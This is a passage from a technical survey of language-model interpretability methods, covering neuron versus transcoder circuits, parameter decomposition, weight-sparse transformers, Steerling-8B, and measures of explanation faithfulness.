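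*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that controls whether the model writes a singular or a plural verb. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were the activations of MLP neurons than when they were the MLP outputs, which are the same activations multiplied by a fixed matrix and added to the residual stream. Nothing in the architecture favours one axis of the residual stream over another, but the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues suspect that this causes the difference by encouraging the model to keep different things in different neurons during training.

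Neurons are therefore a better starting point than arbitrary axes. But since 2023, most researchers have preferred features learned by an auxiliary network, and a smaller group has started to decompose the weights.

### Learned features and their quality scores

The argument for learned features starts from polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings. The label on such a neuron does not show which meaning mattered for a prediction. Researchers moved to learned features largely because the features score higher than neurons on automated interpretability tests, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026).

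Learned features have a clear advantage for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. They looked at the text on which each unit was most active. The feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. If a prediction depends on one fixed phrase, a graph made of features is more likely to identify it.

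But the features also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. One is the size of the dictionary, the number of features the auxiliary network may use. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small model, and the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The larger dictionaries mostly split broad features into narrower ones instead of finding new ones. In the extreme case, a transcoder could keep a separate feature for every example in its training data, which would make every explanation very short but useless.

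Another is the random starting point of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders from different training runs. Features that had a close match in another run accounted for only about 30% of all feature activations in transcoders with 32,000 features, and 14% in those with a million. Two researchers who train transcoders the same way may therefore get graphs of the same prediction with largely different nodes.

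A more basic problem is that the automated scores can fail to distinguish a trained model from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A random copy has learned nothing about language, so one would expect its features to score badly.

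To score a feature, Heap and colleagues had a language model describe it from texts that activated it. They then showed the language model texts with some tokens marked and had it judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity were often similar too. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the description scores fell to near chance.

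Given the control, the likely explanation is that the word "Tuesday" still enters an ordinary random network as the same vector each time, and the random layers turn that vector into a fairly consistent pattern. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern, and "the word Tuesday" would describe the feature accurately, although training did not create the pattern. The random models' features did mostly respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and Heap and colleagues suggest measuring this range as well. The scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small.

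An accurate label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature to compute anything, though this does not show that the features of trained models are artefacts. Tests that change a feature and measure the effect on the output are less prone to this problem, because a random model produces no sensible output.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether learned features give shorter circuits than neurons do. They used a standard set of sentence openings in four grammatical patterns. One opening is "The athlete that the managers", after which the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They paired each opening with one that switched the relevant noun between singular and plural. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 to test it.

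They gave every unit a score for its contribution to the gap between the logits of the two verb forms, kept the units with the highest scores, and set all the others to their average activity. Their measure of faithfulness is the share of the gap that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here *m* is the average gap between the logits, and "nothing" means every unit is at its average. If the gap is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every unit at its average and 4.6 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's units to their averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, little of the gap should remain.

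The result depends on how one scores the units. Earlier studies mostly used integrated gradients, which estimates how sensitive the output is to a unit at several points between the two prompts and averages the estimates. Arora and colleagues also used a method called RelP:

$$\text{score}(v) = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The first factor is the difference in the unit's activity between the prompt $x$ and its counterpart $x'$. The second is the sensitivity of the logit gap to the unit. RelP computes this sensitivity in a simplified copy of the model where the attention weights, the rescaling factors and parts of the neurons' nonlinear function are frozen, much as in attribution graphs. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten.

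With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The feature circuits even had an advantage, because they could include the autoencoder's error term, which nobody can interpret. Neuron circuits need no error term because neurons are part of the original model.

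The researchers then traced 50 questions about state capitals in the chat version of the same model. For the question about the state containing Dallas, the software selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic's researchers had earlier used cross-layer transcoders to find matching groups in a different model. Changing the strength of any group except the "state" group changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

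These results are evidence against the assumption that neurons are useless for tracing, but they don't show whether a person can read a circuit of neurons. The explanation of the Dallas example uses fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons, and the researchers had also excluded 12 neurons from all circuits by hand. For verb agreement, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their verb agreement comparison used sparse autoencoders, and cross-layer transcoders might have done better.

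### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski, working at Anthropic, traced the same model once with neurons and once with transcoders. Many of the nodes matched, which suggests why the two kinds of circuit resemble each other.

Neurons in most recent models are gated, which means that each one multiplies two numbers:

$$a = \sigma(g)\, u$$

Both $g$ and $u$ are weighted sums of the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Because $u$ can be negative, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different input patterns produce each. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as one of these units.

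In 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a small part of each dictionary but were active more than ten times as often as other features. In the later layers of the Gemma models, they made up 58% of activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the last third of the layers, they were at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders. They were much rarer in early layers. A typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder seems to keep the neuron's stronger responses and drop the weaker ones.

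Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the original model's MLP block would respond to small changes in their input, and their responses matched mainly on neuron features. In transcoders with 32,000 features, most of the features that recurred between training runs were neuron features. With a million features, only about half were, so large transcoders apparently also learn other repeatable structure.

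Ameisen and colleagues had reported that neurons make a worse replacement for MLP blocks than transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. But after they trained one additional matrix per layer to correct the output, the neuron version matched the original model's predictions more closely than the transcoders did, although it still reconstructed the MLP blocks' output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

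Transcoders beat neurons in some comparisons. Attribution graphs made of neurons reproduced less of the model's computation than graphs made with one popular family of transcoders, at the sizes researchers normally use. Neurons were also hard to interpret across their full range of activity. One test measured how easily a judge can recognise the texts that activate a unit. Neurons and transcoder features scored similarly on texts from the unit's strongest activations, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably further when the texts came from the whole range. This matters because any of the weaker activations can appear in the explanation of an ordinary token.

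### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Nick Cammarata published on 15 October 2026, argues that most neurons in large models have one central meaning, and that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence against this. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 work that made polysemantic neurons well known.

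The main example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined the old images and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

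Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron adds meanings related to the ones it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think that the neuron combined unrelated things. Another neuron responded to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

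Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Someone tracing a prediction may need only one label for a neuron across all graphs if its meanings are related, but a neuron with unrelated meanings needs a different label from prompt to prompt, which can only be chosen by looking at the other active neurons.

Cammarata supports the claim with two sets of figures. The first comes from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of them, but that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The second comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent open model. This audit looks at "neuron poles". A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's activity can take, like the two units per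 neuron in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

The standard was loosened and the AI tools improved between the 1.7% figure and the 70% and 90% figures, so the rise does not measure how much more interpretable neurons have turned out to be. In the 2023 method, as Heap and colleagues describe it, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and researchers compared the activity that the explanation predicted with the neuron's real activity. A neuron with a single clear meaning would fail if the language model missed that meaning or if the explanation predicted the strength of the activity badly. The new figures count neurons with one main meaning even if they have offshoots, and Cammarata worked with much better AI tools. The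 published numbers do not show how much each change contributed. The 90% also comes from a different model and counts poles instead of whole neurons. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Reactions to the essay varied widely. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" suggested that people may remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length on his blog thezvi, considers it important but overstated and rejects a direct comparison between 1.7% and 90%. A commenter he quotes said that people outside interpretability were the most enthusiastic, while specialists thought the work was merely fine.

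Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports a second objection, that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might have a harmless label but still contribute to a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks.

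Cammarata partly answers the first objection in the essay. He recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats those meanings as similar. He thinks a neuron is often called polysemantic only because nobody has found a good explanation for it yet. But an inventive observer can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so a theme is convincing only if it predicts what else will activate the neuron. The V shape does fairly well by this standard, since it also fits the fox faces, the pool table and the bullet train. A fair test of the 90% figure would check whether descriptions of randomly chosen neurons predict their activity on new text, including weak activity.

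Shabalin and Piotrowski's results are the closest thing to such a test, and they partly support each side. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, which fits Cammarata's claim. Across the full range of activations, neurons were harder to interpret than the features, and a neuron's weaker activations fell into several coherent clusters. These clusters could be Cammarata's offshoots or Nanda's leftover polysemanticity, depending on how closely related one judges them to be.

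Even a correct label may explain less than it seems to. If an image model classifies a photo as a cat, "V shape" may correctly describe one neuron's contribution, but it would be equally true for a car. Other neurons have to distinguish the two, so a reader still needs to know how the neurons combine. Cammarata thinks this gets easier as more neurons have explanations, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. A technical paper is to follow with details of the language model audit, including results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

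### Splitting the weights

Neurons and learned features both describe a model's activity, which changes with every token. The parameters stay the same and contain whatever the model has learned. Parameter decomposition tries to split them into pieces that each do one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach. It aimed for pieces that add up to the original parameters and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. The method took too much computation and was sensitive to its settings, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with one that needs less. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues) then developed another version, called adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, and applied it to a whole language model.

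VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece *c* measures how strongly the input points along the direction $v_c$ and adds a corresponding amount of $u_c$ to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition. A correction term accounts for any part of the matrix the pieces don't capture.

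A second network learns to predict how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece has an importance of 0, removing it, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output. VPD requires this to hold for every combination of unimportant pieces. This stricter rule catches pairs of pieces that cancel each other out. Removing both would not change the output, but removing only one would, so both count as important. There are too many combinations to test them all, so during training the software tries random ones and also searches for the ones that change the output most.

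This rule also discourages the splitting that affects transcoders. If VPD replaced one real mechanism with many narrow copies and marked only one as important for each token, the other copies would sometimes stay on during training and spoil the output. In the experiments, VPD still used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces when given eight times as much capacity.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices (excluding the embedding and unembedding) of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. This yielded about 10,000 working pieces, of which 205 were important for an average token. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* shows a graph for the word "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One path carries information that the subject is female from "princess" through the attention blocks. Another starts at "lost" and raises pronouns such as "her". The researchers also found a piece that responds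 to the eyes of emoticons, and rewrote it so that the model completed every emoticon with a shocked face.

VPD can also divide up the attention weights, which the first attribution graphs took as given. One piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" at the current position, and another responds to "it" at earlier positions. Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", mostly through one head but also through a second. A different pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, a shared mechanism that an analysis treating each head as a unit would have missed.

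The short explanations lose considerable accuracy. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition was also only moderately robust. When the researchers spent 20 steps searching for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, the model's predictions changed somewhat. After 160 steps, they were very far from the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that a good decomposition need not withstand every such search.

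Whether VPD works on larger models is uncertain. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. ASPD ties each piece of the weights to a feature of the model's activity, so the piece is active only when the feature is. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, while VPD evaluates them by the model's final output. In the interpretability test, a language model was given four texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and had to find the odd one out, so guessing would score 0.20.

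| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, read as a decomposition of the weights | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models. In another test, on Qwen-3-8B, Cao and colleagues deleted pieces from the weights to change a chosen feature without changing others. Deleting ASPD's pieces did this 6.7 times as well as deleting randomly chosen ones, and deleting VPD's did no better than random.

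These figures come from the developers of a competing method and cover single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of their model's matrices together. ASPD also drops VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Those scores mostly measure readability, and Heap and colleagues' results with random transformers suggest that readability doesn't prove a piece is real. The deletion test is stronger evidence because it changes the weights and measures the effect.

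Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, which gave 442,368 pieces. They recovered much of the known circuit for "John and Mary" sentences, and deleting one pair of pieces from an attention head strongly weakened the attention pattern that the circuit relies on. Some pieces were still too coarse. For example, one responded to any token after a name, although the circuit depends on which name it was.

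The three kinds of unit overlap, as the second row of the table shows. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is mathematically a special case of their decomposition, and on Qwen-3-8B a transcoder scored about as well as ASPD. Many transcoder features in later layers are close copies of neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects that no single unit will be best for every part of a model. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he described MLP blocks as fairly tractable already and favoured parameter decomposition for attention, with another tool for the residual stream. The evidence that MLP blocks are tractable is reasonably good, at least in later layers. The most detailed demonstration of parameter decomposition on attention so far is in a four-layer model.

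## Can models be built so that their predictions are easier to explain?

Neurons, learned features and pieces of the weights all describe a finished model, but nothing in ordinary training encourages a model to be easy to describe, so some researchers have changed the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero.

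In an ordinary (dense) model, each neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues call these entries residual channels. In a weight-sparse model, each neuron connects to only a few channels. This makes it hard for the model to spread one concept over many channels, as dense models do according to the superposition hypothesis.

### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the software keeps the $k$ largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero:

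$$W_{ij} \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_{ij} & \text{if } |W_{ij}| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest in } W \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$k$ starts at the full size of the matrix and usually shrinks to its final value over the first half of training. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. The researchers also limited activations so that about a quarter of the values at each point in the network are nonzero.

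They then looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks. Each task is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons, attention channels (single entries of a head's query, key or value vectors), and places where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. The edges are single nonzero weights. To find the smallest circuit that performs a task, an optimiser learns a switch $m_i$ for every node:

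$$x_i \rightarrow m_i\, x_i + (1 - m_i)\, \bar{x}_i \qquad \text{minimising} \qquad L_{task} + \beta \sum_i m_i$$

A node works normally when $m_i = 1$ and stays frozen at its average activity $\bar{x}_i$ when $m_i = 0$. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of circuit size relative to accuracy. The target task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

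The averages come from the whole pretraining distribution. If they came only from the task's own prompts, the frozen nodes would still supply whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a string is open, and the circuit would not have to compute it. When Gao and colleagues ran the reverse test, freezing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks collapsed. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

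### A circuit for quotation marks

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The string begins with a single token that combines an opening bracket with either a double or a single quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to this token. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark, while the "quote type classifier" is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one.

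One attention head in layer 10 completes the computation. Its key at each position comes from the quote detector, so only the opening quotation mark has a high key. Its query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark. The value it copies from that position comes from the quote type classifier. At the last token, a positive value raises the score of the closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the closing single mark.

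This explanation covers why the head attended where it did, which the first attribution graphs left out. Four parts carry out most of the computation (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel). They have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that one could understand such a circuit without first choosing a task.

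They also worked out how a model decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this is right, long nested lists should cause mistakes, because the average falls as the list grows. Two open brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The full, unpruned model did fail on such lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also made the model close the list with two brackets. These results are stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict new behaviour.

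Each analysis took a researcher about a day, including some pruning by hand, and the team picked tasks whose circuits looked simple. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly interpretable.

### Smaller circuits, at a price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of accuracy.

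Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros don't save them much work. The training method also still computes updates for the weights it sets to zero. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they rule out using the method to train interpretable frontier models.

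In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both simplicity and predictions. The researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

### Can pruning find the wrong circuit?

A small circuit can perform a task without being the one the model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

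Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned the model only on sentences with one male and one female name, where a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model also got 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender right, so it can't have relied on the second rule. But pruning often found a circuit that failed on nearly all of these same-gender sentences.

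Drori froze removed nodes at zero instead of at their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. So the results show that a search for the smallest circuit can combine parts in ways the full model does not, but they don't show that the quotation mark circuit is wrong. Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

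### Bridges to existing models

Everything so far explains models that OpenAI built to be explained. To say something about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges. Before every attention and MLP block, one small network translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. Training penalises poor translations. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other:

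$$L_{dense \to sparse} = \sum_i \text{KL}\left(y_{dense},\ y_i\right)$$

Here $y_{dense}$ is the dense model's prediction, and $y_i$ is the prediction of a hybrid that switches from the dense model to the sparse model before block *i*. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A matching term covers hybrids that switch from sparse to dense.

The researchers tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed a "quote type" channel from double to single and translated the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. In the other task, changing a channel that marks lines that start with words such as "while" and end in a colon made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

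The results show that the dense model has usable information about the quote type at that point and that the bridge can find it. The two models may still compute the quote type in different ways, because the bridges match activity between blocks, and two blocks can give similar outputs by different means. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and suggest training a bridged model only on text related to a narrow concern such as deception, which would take less computation.

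### The rest of the model

Leo Gao, who led the project, concedes that neurons and connections picked at random are generally much less readable than those in the isolated circuits. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. This limit matters more here than the success on quotation marks, because explaining every token includes tasks without clean circuits.

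Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, put a number on it. They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the weight restored by the rule} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss without the weight} - \text{normal loss}}$$

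If the loss is normally 2.000, rises to 2.010 when the weight is removed, and falls to 2.002 when the weight is restored only where the rule applies, recovery is 0.8. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, restoring it everywhere except where the rule applies recovers at most 0.25, and the rule covers no more than half of all tokens. The stricter figures below count only weights that reliably pass on ten new samples of text.

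| Model | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense counterpart of Drori's model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the share of weights with a short, reliable rule rises to about a quarter among those with the largest effects. But most nonzero weights still have no such rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Some weights may serve several functions or make sense only together with others, in which case a better description might exist at a level other than the individual weight.

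### Towards an interpretable GPT-1

Gao proposes developing stricter measures of interpretability and optimising models for them, which could lead to an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018 with about 117 million parameters. Such a model would be useless as a product today, but researchers could study it for patterns that recur in larger models and use those patterns to build an interpretable GPT-2. In the 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues imagine continuing up to the level of GPT-3. The plan depends on sparse and dense models of different sizes sharing such patterns. The bracket error that appeared in both kinds of model is some evidence that they do, but only for a very simple behaviour.

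Progress toward larger interpretable models was limited in 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million parameters that choose steps in formal proofs, but at most 90% of their weights were zero. In November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still described interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

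Progress was clearer on making randomly chosen neurons readable. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts neuron activity instead of weights. Each MLP block in its five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute at any token. The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description and used it to judge which new texts activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

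Small circuits also reproduced individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons alone preserve 95% of it. Some respond to single words such as "something", others to hunger, and later ones promote verbs such as "eat". For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough, and the median was 12. However, these circuits leave out attention. Removing the 11 neurons also still left a fifth of the original probability, so other parts of the model can produce "eat" too.

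Because the model's real units are known, researchers can also use it to test transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues gave a transcoder exactly as many features as one MLP block had neurons. Its features matched the neurons' output vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. Even under these favourable conditions, the transcoder recovered the units only approximately.

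### A model with labelled concepts

Steerling-8B is much larger, with 8 billion parameters, and has a different kind of built-in explanation. Guide Labs presents it in *Steerling-8B* (2026), published on 23 February, as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The model fills in masked positions, several at a time, instead of always writing one token per forward pass.

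Its transformer layers are followed by a concept module, which rewrites their output as a sum of about 33,000 "known" concepts, about 100,000 "discovered" ones and a remainder. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the logit of a token *y* as

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept *c* and $\rho(y)$ is the contribution of the remainder. This is direct logit attribution with concepts in place of heads and MLP blocks, and the sum is exact.

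The names of the known concepts come from an automated analysis of text, not from the model's activity. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens. During training, Steerling-8B learned to activate the concepts that matched these labels. It scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

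Training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises this objection. The design partly addresses it because the concepts lie on the path to the output, so changing one changes the logits by a known amount. Guide Labs also reports that over 84% of the contribution to tokens passes through the concept module and that removing the rest has little effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which the model formed without labels.

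The rest of the objection is that the names may be inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues describe concept leakage, in which a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to the logit would be correct, but its label would be incomplete. Leakage seems hard to avoid when the labels are this broad. They apply to whole passages, typically of about 150 tokens, and a topic such as "Genetic alteration methodologies" can't determine the next word. The information that determines it must come from the discovered concepts, the remainder, or details of the known concepts that their names don't mention.

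The labels therefore describe only the last step of the computation, and their accuracy is uncertain. For the Colosseum prompt, Steerling-8B's labels might show that a concept for Italian geography made "Italy" more likely, but not how the earlier layers got from "Colosseum" to that concept. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of interpretability does not mean "total mechanistic transparency". The link to training data is even weaker, because the model retrieves passages that it represents similarly to its output, whether or not they influenced what it learned.

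## How can one tell whether an explanation is true and complete?

In Steerling-8B, the concepts' contributions add up exactly to each logit, but the concepts may still be mislabeled. An attribution graph can likewise match the model exactly on one prompt, with a plausible label on every node, and still misdescribe how the model works.

Researchers check explanations with tests that vary in strictness. The most lenient compare only the outputs of two models. The strictest would replace a model's internal activity with what the written explanation predicts, and require the model to work as well as before.

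### Matching the next token

Ameisen and colleagues ran their replacement model without error corrections and counted how often its most likely token was the same as the original model's:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y\, p_{repl}(y \mid x_i) = \arg\max_y\, p_{orig}(y \mid x_i)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two tokens match on prompt $x_i$ and 0 if they differ. The 50% for the 18-layer model comes from short passages of the Pile, a public collection of text. It excludes tokens that the original model predicted with over 80% confidence, which are the easiest to imitate, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. But the replacement model keeps the original attention blocks, so the 50% reflects only errors in the MLP blocks.

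In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still put the figure for cross-layer transcoders at about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The two numbers would be comparable only if the second study's prompts were as hard as Anthropic's.

High agreement shows that the features carry enough information to pick the right token, but not that they compute it the way the model does. Agreement also ignores differences in probability, so two models can both choose "Italy" when one gives it 90% and the other 35%. Researchers therefore often report the KL divergence between the two distributions as well.

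### How small errors compound

The transcoder that reached 50% had a normalised reconstruction error of only about 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues measured this error by feeding the original model's activity to the features at every layer. When the replacement model runs on its own, each layer instead receives a residual stream distorted by the earlier substitutes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each MLP substitute adds a new error equal to 2% of the size of the residual stream, and that each layer amplifies the existing error by 10%. The error after layer $\ell$ is then

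$$e_{\ell} = 1.1\, e_{\ell-1} + 0.02$$

| MLP blocks passed | Error relative to the residual stream |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 12 | 43% |
| 17 | 81% |

An error that looks negligible in any one MLP block grows to almost the size of the signal across the 18-layer model's 17 blocks. Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so they may grow more slowly than this.

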